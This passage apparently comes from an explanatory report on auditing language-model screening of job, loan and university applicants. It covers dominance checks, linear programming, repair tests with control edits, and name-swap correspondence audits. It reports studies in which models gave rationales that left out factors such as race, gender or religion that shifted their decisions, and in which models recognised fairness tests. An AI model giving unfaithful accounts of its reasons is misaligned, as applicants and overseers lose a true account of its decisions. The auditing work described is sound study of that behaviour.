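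All eight reasons are true. Each rejected applicant would have passed with adequate experience, and the strength named for each accepted applicant added the most points. The original cross-applicant test counts all 16 pairs of an accepted and a rejected applicant as contradictions, because every applicant has short experience. The reason model counts 4, and it would count none if the stated reason for each acceptance included the applicant's two biggest strengths.

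So a conflict is better evidence that a rationale is incomplete than that it is unsound. Under this points system, Gus would have failed without his skills. The conflict could also come from noise, if one of the two decisions would have gone the other way on another run.

A false reason can also pass the test. The model that accepts anyone with a skill of 7 or more, but cites limited experience for its rejections, never rejects anyone with strong skills (if "strong" means at least 7). So if it cites "strong skills" for every acceptance, its reasons will never conflict.

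### Decisions that no weights can explain

Even without any stated reasons, a set of decisions can rule out a weighted sum without violating dominance. Suppose there are two criteria, and a model accepts applicants who score (9, 1) and (1, 9) but rejects one who scores (6, 6). With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and a cutoff $t$, a weighted sum would need

$$9w_1 + w_2 \ge t, \qquad w_1 + 9w_2 \ge t, \qquad 6w_1 + 6w_2 < t.$$

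Adding the first two inequalities and halving the result gives $5(w_1 + w_2) \ge t$. Combined with the third, this means that $5(w_1 + w_2) > 6(w_1 + w_2)$, which is impossible unless a weight is negative. An employer who claimed that this model adds up scores using non-negative weights would therefore be wrong. The decisions do fit the disjunctive rule "accept anyone with one outstanding strength".

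This doesn't rule out every additive rule. If the model squares each score before adding, the totals are 82, 82 and 72, and a cutoff of 80 fits the decisions. *A preference learning framework for multiple criteria sorting* (2019) covers additive rules ranging from those with straight-line scales to those with any scale that never falls as the score rises. With only two criteria, scales that never fall can fit every set of decisions that a monotone rule can fit, so an auditor who allows them all is left with only the dominance test.

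With more criteria, some decisions defeat even curved scales. Suppose four applicants are alike except for the following features.

| Strength | Weakness | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Strong skills | Short experience | Accept |
| Strong writing | Career gap | Accept |
| Strong skills | Career gap | Reject |
| Strong writing | Short experience | Reject |

Each strength and each weakness appears once among the accepted applicants and once among the rejected ones, so any additive rule gives the two pairs the same combined total. But the accepted pair must total at least twice the cutoff, and the rejected pair must total less than that, so no additive rule fits these decisions. The decisions don't violate dominance, and if the model cites each applicant's one strength or weakness, its reasons don't conflict either. The decisions must come from noise or from an interaction between factors. For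 example, a career gap might make technical skills out of date without affecting someone's writing.

### The general check

For a longer file, the auditor can use *linear programming*, a standard method for finding the best values of unknown quantities subject to linear inequalities. If $x_{ij}$ is applicant $i$'s score on criterion $j$, the problem is to

$$\text{maximise } \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} \sum_j w_j x_{ij} \ge t & \text{for each accepted applicant } i,\\ \sum_j w_j x_{ij} \le t - \varepsilon & \text{for each rejected applicant } i,\\ w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1. \end{cases}$$

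If the largest possible $\varepsilon$ is above zero, some weights fit all the decisions, and otherwise none do. Equivalently, no weights fit if and only if some weighted average of the accepted applicants is no better on any criterion than some weighted average of the rejected ones. For the applicants with (9, 1), (1, 9) and (6, 6), the largest possible $\varepsilon$ is −1, and the accepted applicants average (5, 5), which is worse than the rejected applicant's (6, 6) on both criteria.

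For Ana and Ben, the best $\varepsilon$ is 3, with all the weight on skill and none on experience. Finding weights that fit doesn't show that the model used them, and in this case they would make Ana's rationale false. *Robust stochastic sorting with interacting criteria hierarchically structured* shows how to add a decision-maker's own statements to such a program, for example that one criterion matters more than another. An auditor could do the same with a rationale. If "limited experience" means that Ana would have passed with an experience of 5, the extra constraint is

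$$6w_1 + 5w_2 + 8w_3 \ge t.$$

The program still has a solution, but experience can no longer have zero weight. If adding a rationale leaves no solution, no weighted sum fits both the decisions and the reasons. *Robust stochastic sorting with interacting criteria hierarchically structured* (2020) points to procedures for finding the cause.

The auditor can also allow more flexible rules. *Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria* (2019) scores each criterion using connected straight segments, which can approximate any curve if there are enough of them, and adds interactions between criteria. More flexible rules fit more files, so the auditor will find fewer failures, but each failure will rule out more of the rules the model could be using.

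| Decisions | Weighted sum | Additive rule with curved scales | Any monotone rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept (9, 1) and (1, 9), reject (6, 6) | Can't fit | Fits | Fits |
| The four applicants with one strength and one weakness | Can't fit | Can't fit | Fits |
| Reject Ana (6, 3, 8), accept Cal (6, 3, 7) | Can't fit | Can't fit | Can't fit |

One random reversal can make the program fail. With a noisy model, it is more useful to count how many decisions the auditor would have to remove before some weights fit the rest, and to check whether that count is higher than we would expect from repeated runs.

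### When the order of priority changes

The employer could reply that Gus's references made his skills count for more, acting as what Dancy calls an intensifier. A model might reasonably discount claimed skills until a referee confirms them. Strong skills would then outweigh short experience for Gus but not for Fay, and "strong skills" could be the right reason to give him.

Horty's wider theory of reasons allows for this. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes two versions of the theory, one with a fixed order of priority among reasons and one in which reasons themselves set the order, so it can differ from case to case. An auditor who finds a conflict between two rationales has ruled out only a fixed order. But the employer's reply is also a claim about other applicants, so the auditor can check whether strong skills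 count for more among those with good references.

### Turning text into factors

All these checks need a table of factors or scores, but real applications and rationales are prose, so someone has to decide whether Ana's 6 for skill counts as "strong". If it does, and the model accepted Ben for "strong skills", the reasons given for the two decisions conflict, but if "strong" starts at 7, they don't. Horty has extended the reason model to features that come in degrees, but this requires a more complicated priority order.

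Language models can do some of the coding. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) had some models write short passages illustrating 26 factors from trade secret law and other models label them. The labels matched a human check on 217 of 220 passages (98.6%). But the passages were only two to four sentences long, and Zhang and Ashley kept only those whose intended factor a second model had confirmed. A simple classifier that used only words and pairs of adjacent words also told the factors apart almost perfectly. CVs are probably harder to code, since MiniMax-M3 missed most of the removed qualifications in the audit by Roy and colleagues.

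The auditor's list of factors may also be incomplete. In *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* (2024), a language model found a factor, or a subdivision of one, that could be added to an existing list. If the auditor's list has no entry for references, the auditor would record even a complete rationale for accepting Gus in the table as only "strong skills", creating a false conflict.

Formal reasoning can't correct mistakes in its inputs. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system that matches patients to clinical trials. A language model translates the trial's requirements and the patient's record into logical formulas, and a separate program derives the decision from them. The decision always follows from the formulas, but if the language model mistranslates the patient's record, the system can give a consistent reason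 for the wrong decision.

### Use with language models

No published study appears to have used the reason model to check a language model's decisions against its rationales. Di Florio and colleagues suggest that logical models of precedent could help verify classifiers that predict legal outcomes, but their framework is theoretical. Freedman and Toni collected suitable data, because their models named one decisive attribute with each choice, but they compared those attributes with a fitted equation rather than with each other.

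The closest experiment, in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025), tested whether models can analyse conflicts between cases that someone else has already coded. The models were given pairs of trade secret cases with four factors each, and a chart of the legal concerns that each factor supported. The hardest task was to find every significant difference between the cases, meaning one that left a gap in the argument which no other factor filled. Fay's lack of references would be one if nothing else made up for it. The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found exactly the right set in only 11% to 34% of the 253 problems. Newer models may do much better, but an auditor who has the factors in a table doesn't need a language model for this step, because an ordinary program can compare every pair without error.

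## Does removing the cited weakness change the decision?

A model that decides on skill alone but always cites limited experience can pass both a dominance test and a check for conflicting reasons. It fails this test when an auditor adds experience to Ana's application and resubmits it, because her result doesn't change.

In a *repair test*, the auditor edits a rejected application to remove the cited fault, leaves the rest unchanged, and asks the model to decide again. Ben's skill and Gus's references can't explain the result, because Ana is the only applicant involved. But the auditor needs to be able to run the model with the employer's prompt.

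### The control edit

Adding two years of work to Ana's CV also makes it longer and changes its wording, and the model might react to either. So the auditor makes a second version, with an edit of similar length in the same place that has nothing to do with experience. The effect of the repair is then

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{repaired}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{control edit}).$$

Without the control, the auditor could easily mistake instability for an effect of the repair. Changes in presentation alone reversed 41.4% of one small model's choices in Chen and Xiao's study. If a screener that unstable reversed 45% of its rejections after a repair, the repair would have caused very few of those reversals.

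Tests of larger models need the control too. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) asked models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families to rate the risk of prompts from 1 to 5 and name the features that influenced the rating most. Replacing the passage behind the first-named feature changed the rating 70.6% of the time when the replacement was a different kind of risk, and 31.1% of the time when it was another example of the same risk.

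It can be hard to change one fact about a person without changing others, since someone with ten more years of experience is probably older. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations, includes two kinds of instruction for editing a CV statement. One lists related facts that the editor must not change, and the other lets the editor adjust them so that the statement still makes sense. The first kind is usually better for a repair test, because if Ana's age changed too, the model might be reacting to that. However, it can produce a CV that no real person could have.

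The model also has to detect the repair. Roy and colleagues tested four models, and all of them reliably detected preferred qualifications added to a resume. This is encouraging because a repair usually adds something.

### A failed repair

Eli has 4 for skill, 3 for experience and 6 for writing. Under the usual formula he scores 4.1, and the model rejects him for limited experience. The auditor raises his experience to 6, which brings his score to 5.0, and the model rejects him again. His limited experience did lower his score by 0.9, but he was so far below the cutoff that removing this weakness didn't change the decision.

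An auditor who can see scores can see the effect of removing the weakness, because the score rose from 4.1 to 5.0. If the model gives only decisions, the auditor can run each version many times and compare acceptance rates. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out that a test based only on the top answer counts a shift in an answer's probability from 49% to 51% as a change but ignores a shift from 1% to 49%.

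For Eli, even the acceptance rate is not much help. Under the slightly noisy model from the section on estimating weights, his chance of acceptance rises from 0.05% to 1.8%, compared with Ana's rise from 12% to 60%. Twenty runs of each version would show Ana's improvement clearly, but Eli's would take around 800 to be as clear. In that model, the effect of a small change in experience on the chance of acceptance $p$ is

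$$\frac{dp}{d(\text{experience})} = 1.2\,p\,(1-p),$$

which is largest when $p$ is one half. The auditor should therefore choose rejected applicants who were close to the cutoff. The results will then describe close cases, and a model might give worse reasons for hopeless ones.

Another remedy is to ask the model for all its reasons and remove all the weaknesses it cites at once. If it cites both modest skill and limited experience against Eli, we would improve both.

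| Version of Eli | Skill | Experience | Writing | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4.1 | Reject |
| Experience repaired | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5.0 | Reject |
| Skill repaired | 6 | 3 | 6 | 5.1 | Reject |
| Both repaired | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | Accept |

Neither repair is enough alone, but together they just get him accepted. Testing each repair separately is still necessary. A model that looked only at skill, with a cutoff of 6, would accept the version with both repairs too, but it would also accept the one with only skill repaired, which would show that experience didn't affect its decision. Without the separate tests, a model could pass by citing every feature of the application.

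### Faults that are each enough for a rejection

Scores and acceptance rates may not show whether a cited weakness mattered when a model applies floors, or minimum requirements for individual factors. If an applicant is below two floors, fixing one weakness may change neither measure, even though both weaknesses are true reasons for the rejection.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives an example from US public housing. A family has more than $100,000 in net assets and also owns a home it could live in, and either fact alone disqualifies it. The language model Gemma-4-12B correctly cited the assets to explain the rejection. If the family brought its assets under the limit and applied again, the home would still disqualify it.

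In this study, fixed rules made every decision and the language models only wrote the explanations, so the true reasons were known exactly. The seven rule systems included food assistance and student aid. In six of them, when a decision had two or more reasons, fixing just one would almost never have reversed it. A single fix reverses the decision only if it changes a fact that all the reasons share.

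For denials with several reasons, Arunkumar V checked whether changing the facts cited in an explanation could reverse the decision. Changing them could reverse it in 49% of cases where the explanation covered one true reason in full, and in 48% of cases where it covered none in full. So when changing the cited facts doesn't reverse such a denial, that is almost no evidence that the cited reason was false. Asking for every rule behind the denial helped all 14 open models that had room to improve, so an auditor should probably ask for a complete list before changing any facts.

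Single repairs often fail under weighted sums too. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) trained a logistic regression on data about applicants for home-equity credit. Of the people it rejected, 41.0% could get approved by changing one feature and 36.8% only by changing two or more, while 22.2% had no way to get approved. These figures exclude changes a person can't make, such as becoming younger. An auditor editing a file can make those changes and would see somewhat fewer failures. A larger repair can also fail where a smaller one works. Another of their models would approve one applicant who reduced their use of available credit from 99% to 66%, but not to 55%, so it is worth trying several sizes before deciding that a repair has failed.

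### Earlier tests of explanations

Researchers edited inputs to test explanations before anyone tried repairs like these. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) introduced a test that inserts words into a question. If the answer changes, the new explanation should mention at least one of the inserted words. Siegel and colleagues describe a model judging whether the horses in a scene are scrawny. When they added "joyous" before "horses", the model's answer shifted and its explanation now cited the horses' joy.

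That test looks for influences the explanation leaves out, whereas a repair test checks whether a cited influence was real. A model can pass the older test by repeating the whole question as its explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses the older test, and notes that an unchanged answer does not show whether the explanation is faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has the model propose an edit that should reverse its answer, then checks whether it does.

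### Rastogi's repair test

Rastogi came closest to running a full repair test with controls, though the candidates were quiz answers such as films, not job applicants. He tested six small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each model saw a question and a short profile of every option, chose one, and said which option it had ruled out and what that option's profile lacked.

One question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence to that profile saying the director died in 2010. The sentence came from another film's profile and wasn't true of this one, but the model's only stated objection was that the information was missing. The model then switched to *The Hole in the Wall*.

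As a control, he added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length to the same profile, and the model kept its original choice. He also tried both sentences in the profile of a third film that the model had never mentioned. If a missing date of death counts against films in general, supplying one should make this film more attractive too. He then asked every question again with no edits, and all 1,264 choices stayed the same, so random variation can't explain the switches.

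The table gives the odds ratio for each comparison. For the first, Rastogi counted 25 questions where the model chose the edited option after the repair but not after the irrelevant sentence, and 7 where the reverse happened. Dividing 25 by 7 gives an odds ratio of 3.57, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.54 to 8.26. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after he corrected for twelve comparisons.

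| Comparison | Three models, four options | Three other models, four options | First three models, six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named fact against irrelevant sentence, in the rejected option | 3.57* | 1.67 | 2.13 |
| Named fact against irrelevant sentence, in the unmentioned option | 2.83 | 3.25 | 4.40* |
| Named fact, in the rejected option against the unmentioned one | 1.89 | 0.83 | 2.04* |
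| Irrelevant sentence, in the rejected option against the unmentioned one | 2.11 | 1.22 | 4.00* |

The ratio of 3.57 is real evidence for the stated reasons, and the result holds when any one of the three models is left out. But the difference of 18 questions is only about 5% of the roughly 380 in that comparison. The repair sentences also read more naturally in their new profiles than the irrelevant ones did. In the third of questions where the two were closest in fluency, the ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant.

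Rastogi designed the experiment mainly to detect an effect in the unmentioned option with the first three models. That result, 2.83, was not significant after the correction. The corresponding result with six options remained significant, but it depended on one model.

Rastogi's strongest result was unrelated to the model's stated reasons. With six options, cases where an irrelevant sentence attracted the model only in the rejected option's profile were four times as common as cases where it did so only in the unmentioned option's profile. The rejected option was probably the runner-up, so a smaller change could put it first. Rastogi could test this properly on only one model, and the result was inconclusive.

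A narrowly rejected applicant may succeed after almost any edit, so an auditor who repairs that applicant's file could get the same effect. The auditor therefore has to make the control edit in the same applicant's file. Choosing cases close to the cutoff helps with Eli's problem but makes this control more important.

### Tasks closer to screening

Pawar and colleagues also tested a decision that weighs many factors. Eight models matched each of 100 invented clients with one of 13 financial advisers, using 18 facts about the client, and named the three facts that had influenced them most. The researchers then replaced each named fact with a very different one. The recommendation changed 73.1% of the time for the first fact named, 58.3% for the second and 48.2% for the third. In the two-option choices where Freedman and Toni had reason to doubt the stated attribute, changing that attribute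 changed the decision 36.0% of the time.

So the facts these models cited usually mattered, and the order was informative on average. But with 13 advisers available, a fairly small edit may be enough to change the choice, and moving a client's wealth from one end of the scale to the other is a larger edit than most repairs.

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) deals with alerts about possible money laundering, where investigators want to know what would change a decision. The conditions that a basic system gave for reversing its decision were correct 41% of the time. Adding a step to check them raised this to 58%.

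Nobody seems to have published a test on job applicants that repairs a fault the model itself names and includes a control edit for comparison. Castleman and colleagues and Roy and colleagues edited qualifications in CVs, but they chose those qualifications from the job descriptions, not from the models' reasons. An auditor could easily adapt their materials, for example by submitting a backend engineer's CV with no evidence of SQL, a database language, and restoring the evidence if the model cites its absence. The auditor would need scores, because a model like MiniMax-M3, which shortlisted every version of the backend CV, would never reject the applicant.

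### Faults that the application refutes

Some stated reasons are false even before the auditor edits the profile. When Rastogi's models gave a specific reason for ruling out an option, about 32% of the time they listed as missing something that was in the profile. The rate was almost the same whether or not he had asked for a reason. The true figure may be a little lower, because his automatic check could mistake "studied" followed by a year for a date of death.

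A stated reason can be checked against the applicant's CV, without comparing the applicant with anyone else or editing the CV. If a model rejects an engineer for having no SQL experience and her CV describes two years of writing SQL queries, the reason is false, however the model weighs its criteria. This check works best on claims that something is absent. "Limited experience" is harder to refute because it is a matter of degree, though "less than three years of experience" can be compared with the dates on the CV.

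A false reason may still be faithful if the model overlooked the SQL work. The auditor can test this by moving the SQL work to the top of the CV and, in a control version, moving something irrelevant there instead. If only the first change gets the engineer accepted, the model had probably missed the SQL work and rejected her for lacking it. If neither does, the auditor has the same problem as with Eli and needs the engineer's scores. The engineer can point to the line in her CV and ask for a new decision without waiting for the result.

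## Does changing something the reason never mentions change the decision?

A repair test shows whether the weakness a model cited affected its decision, but not whether something else did too. If a model rejected Ana for lack of experience but would have accepted her under a man's name, more experience might still have changed the decision. The model's stated reason would then pass the repair test while leaving out part of the cause. To find such an omission, the auditor changes only Ana's name and keeps her experience the same.

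### Correspondence audits

Economists have long tested employers this way using *correspondence audits*, in which they send out fictitious applications that match except for one signal, such as a name, and compare the replies. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with invented résumés, randomly giving each a White-sounding or African American-sounding name. Résumés with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks, and the gap was about the same across occupations, industries and employer sizes.

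They also varied the quality of the résumés, and its effect depended on the name. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs field experiments on poverty, the better résumés got 30% more callbacks than the weaker ones under White-sounding names, but not significantly more under Black-sounding names.

Employers who don't call an applicant back seldom explain why, so these audits could only compare outcomes. A language model gives a reason for its decision on each version, so the auditor can also check whether the reason changed and whether either reason mentions the altered feature.

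| Decision | Reasons | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No sign that the feature mattered, though it may have moved the score |
| Same | Different | The applicant has several true weaknesses, or the model's reasons are unstable |
| Different | At least one mentions the feature | The model disclosed the influence, which may still be unlawful |
| Different | Neither mentions the feature | The reasons are incomplete, if repeated runs confirm the difference |

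### No trade-off to appeal to

Suppose the auditor resubmits Ana's application as Adam's, and the model accepts it. When Ben got in, the employer could point to his three extra points of skill. But Adam's scores are the same as Ana's, so any fixed rule that depends only on those scores must treat them alike. This includes weighted sums, floors and interactions, and even rules that penalise an improvement, which a dominance test can't rule out.

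The employer also can't explain the different decisions by pointing to a strength the auditor didn't record. The two applications are identical except for the name, so anything the auditor missed is in both. To defend the decisions as consistent, the employer would have to say that the name itself was relevant.

But this doesn't make Ana's rationale unsound. Suppose the model uses the usual formula and adds 0.6 points for a man's name. Adam scores 6.1 and gets in. Two more points of experience would still have got Ana in, so her rationale is true, but it leaves out that a man with the same application wouldn't have needed the extra experience.

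### Searching for factors nobody thought of

An auditor who varies only names will miss the effects of other factors. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of what to vary.

1. They sorted the applications for a task into ten groups of similar texts and showed three from each group to OpenAI's o3. It proposed factors that might sway a decision, without seeing any decisions.
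2. A second model wrote two versions of each application, one with more of the factor and one with less. Another model threw out factors whose edits also changed something else, which removed 42% of the candidates.
3. The model under test reasoned about each version and gave a yes or a no. The researchers started with small samples and enlarged them for the factors that still looked promising.
4. They kept a factor if it shifted the decisions and the model's reasoning seldom cited it.

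For the last step they used *McNemar's test*, which ignores every pair that got the same decision twice. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which the model accepted only the version with the factor, and $c$ the number in which it accepted only the other one. If the factor has no effect, $b$ and $c$ should be about equal, and

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

should usually fall between −2 and 2. With 30 flips one way and 10 the other, $z$ is 3.2. Arcuschin and colleagues required stronger evidence than the usual 5% standard, because someone who tests dozens of factors will find a few apparent effects by luck.

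A factor counted as unmentioned if the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the flipped pairs. Paraphrasing the factor or dismissing it as "not a factor" counted as citing it, but repeating it in a summary of the application did not. Moving the threshold somewhat would change little, because only 8% of the factors tested at this stage had citation rates between 20% and 40%.

The tests covered Gemma 3 in two sizes, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4, using 1,336 résumés, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. They produced 49 findings, some of which concern the same thing signalled in different ways. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. In hiring, five of the six models favoured women and four favoured applicants with Black-sounding names. Both Gemma models approved more loans when the applicant wrote formally.

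In the paper's opening example, two loan applications to Claude Sonnet 4 differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude rejected one, treating the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither response cited religion. Across the test, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

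In another pair, a janitor reported an income of $156,564 and wanted to borrow $115,486 for a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude found the income inconsistent with his job, suspected fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, Claude called the income strong and approved the loan.

To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a Gemma model to favour certain applicants and either hide this or say so. The method caught 34 of the 40 hidden preferences and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. In the main tests, the models' reasoning left out some factors that changed decisions but mentioned many others, such as international experience and how near the applicant lived.

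### One résumé, two names

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, print two complete responses from Claude Sonnet 4 to the same résumé. They asked the model whether to interview the candidate for a job at Meta, with more than 200 applicants and 20 interview places. The résumé described about 20 years of IT work in the military and government, an engineering degree and experience supervising staff.

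The candidate got an interview under the name Tamika Williams but was turned down under the name Todd Baker. Claude noted that Williams's experience was all in government and that her résumé could look more polished, but judged her skills transferable and worth an interview "despite some format issues". It raised the same two concerns about Baker but decided that they kept him out of the top tier. It also objected that he hadn't given a location, though Williams hadn't either.

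In this setting, Claude chose Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision flipped on 63 résumés, and the reasoning for those never mentioned race or gender. (Williams and Baker differ in both, so their pair can't show which one mattered.)

How differently the models treated the groups depended on the prompt. With a short prompt that warned against discrimination, they treated the groups almost alike. When Karvonen and Marks added Meta's description of its culture and asked for only a yes or no, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. Asking for brief reasoning first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10%. That last test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Claude Sonnet 4, because Claude Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everyone. An auditor who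 uses a simpler prompt than the employer's could easily miss the effect.

The clash between the two reasons is striking, but it adds little to the flip itself. Any model that writes sensible explanations will call a weakness decisive when it rejects someone and outweighed when it accepts them. Two runs on a single unchanged application could produce the same pair of responses, if the decisions happened to differ. To show that ethnicity changed how Claude read the janitor's income, the auditor would have to count how often Claude doubts such incomes in each version across many pairs. (People also shift their criteria to suit a candidate they favour, which a later section covers.)

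### Does asking for a reason change the bias?

If a model decides differently when asked to explain its decision, an audit of its decisions without explanations is weak evidence about its decisions with them. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Small Changes, Big Impact* on 18 models, using jobs in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each of 100 nameless résumés by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a particular ethnicity and gender. They ran every test with and without asking the model for two or three sentences of explanation before its decision.

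When the models compared each version with the plain résumé, the gap in win rates between the best- and worst-treated groups averaged 6.5 percentage points without an explanation and 7.2 with one. When they scored résumés one at a time, the gap in how often a group got the top score rose from 6.3 points without an explanation to 7.2 with one. Tan and colleagues suggest that asking for explanations may amplify bias, but the evidence is weak, because bias fell in some models and rose in others, and none of the four tests of the overall direction was statistically significant.

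Vohra and Ravikiran found slight evidence to the contrary. When they reran part of their hiring test on two models with reasoning switched on, a small ratings advantage for Black-sounding names shrank. Together with Karvonen and Marks's results, this suggests that the effect of asking for reasons varies with the model and the prompt. The auditor should therefore ask for a rationale if the employer does.

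### Small averages and single applicants

Most of these average effects are small, and they vary across models. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 give each of about 361,000 invented résumés a score out of 100. Black men scored 0.3 points lower than comparable White men, which lowered their chance of being hired by 1.4 percentage points when the cutoff was 80. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran 24,024 paired tests on each of 14 models and found that the direction of the racial bias reversed between older and newer models. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five recent models and found that no effect of race in hiring, lending or medical triage remained after correcting for the number of comparisons.

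Even a real average effect can be weak evidence about one applicant's rationale. Arcuschin and colleagues ran each version of an application only once, with some randomness in the output, so chance alone must have flipped the decision in some pairs. We can use McNemar's formula to estimate how many decisions flipped in each direction from the size of an effect, its p-value and the number of pairs.

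| Factor and model | Pairs tested | Flips in favour of the preferred group | Flips against it | Favourable flips beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 1,490 | about 120 | about 30 | 75% |
| Gender, Gemini 2.5 Flash, university | 1,290 | about 130 | about 75 | 42% |

The last column assumes that chance flips are equally common in both directions and that all flips against the preferred group are due to chance. For ethnicity, this means that about 30 of the 120 favourable flips are also due to chance and that ethnicity caused the other 90 or so. Under the same assumptions, gender caused only about 55 of the 130 favourable flips in its test.

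The researchers illustrate the gender effect with a school leaver who had perfect grades and an SAT score of 1130. Gemini rejected Christopher Taylor, citing the SAT score, but admitted Christina Taylor, saying the score might not reflect her potential. If this pair is typical of the favourable flips, the difference between its two decisions is somewhat more likely to be due to chance than to gender. The evidence that gender affected Gemini's decisions overall is still strong.

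The same difficulty affects newer models. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol score 572 unchanged CVs seven times each, and used the five with the highest average scores in each pool as the reference shortlist. They then added a name or a demographic label to one CV at a time and counted how often a shortlisted candidate dropped out of the top five.

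| Model | Shortlist lost when nothing changed | Top-five candidates lost after a demographic edit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.6% | 24.5% to 50.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.3% | 3.7% to 14.8% |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because a rerun rescores every CV while the edit changes only one. Still, an auditor who saw a candidate drop off GPT-6 Luna's shortlist after the name was changed would have little reason to attribute the drop to the name. Much smaller effects were detectable with JEV, which lost only 2.9% of its shortlist between runs, but that model returns probabilities without writing any text, so it gives no reasons to check.

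An average near zero can also hide what look like large differences for individuals. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall effect of surnames that signal caste in India. But after they removed two qualifications from an IT résumé, GPT-OSS-120B scored it 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, though both had scored 85 with the full résumé. Other pairs differed in the opposite direction. Caste may have affected different résumés in opposite directions, or the scores may just have been noisy.

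The remedy is to run both versions many times, as with suspected dominance violations. Suppose Gemini admitted Christopher in 45 runs out of 100 and Christina in 65. That would be good evidence that gender affected the decisions on this application, but the effect would account for only about 20 of Christina's 65 admissions. The auditor should also read the reasons from all 200 runs, because if only one response in ten mentions gender, the other nine applicants aren't told that it may have affected their decisions.

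### What else the edit changes

A name can suggest social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring class from the names in their study, but Vohra and Ravikiran say that the study's design can't separate the two. Other edits can also suggest skills. A robotics club might suggest a man, as Tan and colleagues intended, but it might also suggest someone who can solve technical problems. Arcuschin and colleagues found that QwQ-32B favoured résumés that mentioned fluent Spanish, which a recruiter could reasonably value even in a job that doesn't require it. A rationale that omits an influence is incomplete whether that influence is a demographic trait or a relevant skill, but the complaint against the employer is different.

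Karvonen and Marks removed applicants' names and signalled race through membership of a college's alumni network. The open models they tested favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White. The colleges also differ in prestige, which could explain the preference. To separate the two, the researchers found a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished Black from White applicants in an unrelated set of examples, and adjusted the activity to a neutral midpoint. This greatly reduced the preference for Howard and Morehouse, so the colleges probably affected the decisions largely through race. An auditor without access to the model's internals can't do this, but can try several signals of the same trait and check whether they change the decisions in the same way.

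Adding text is riskier than swapping it, so adding a sentence about religion requires a control edit, as in a repair test. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), models forced to choose between two equivalent résumés tended to choose the one with neutral filler over one with any ethnic markers, apparently because they favored a section that looked complete.

Those models also overwhelmingly picked whichever candidate came first. When they had to choose, one group's selection rate appeared to be 39% of another's. The gap disappeared when they could declare a tie, which seven of the nine models did at least 94% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran got a tie every time they showed one profile under four names, but they also got ties when the four differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked an open-ended question about the purpose of such requests, the models described them as tests of fairness or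 bias 89% of the time. It is therefore better to submit Ana's and Adam's applications separately, so that neither request reveals the test.

### Unequal spread

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a subtler objection to audits of employers in 1993. Neumark (2010) explains in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* that the problem arises when qualities the employer can't see vary more widely in one group than in the other, even if the two groups are identical on average, both on paper and in those unseen qualities.

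Suppose an applicant's merit is $X + u$, where $X$ is what the résumé shows and $u$ is everything else. In both groups $u$ averages zero and follows a bell curve, but its standard deviation $\sigma$ is 1 in one group and 2 in the other. If the employer accepts anyone above a cutoff $c$, the chance of acceptance is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{X - c}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

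| Résumé | Accepted, $\sigma = 1$ | Accepted, $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point below the cutoff | 16% | 31% |
| 1 point above the cutoff | 84% | 69% |

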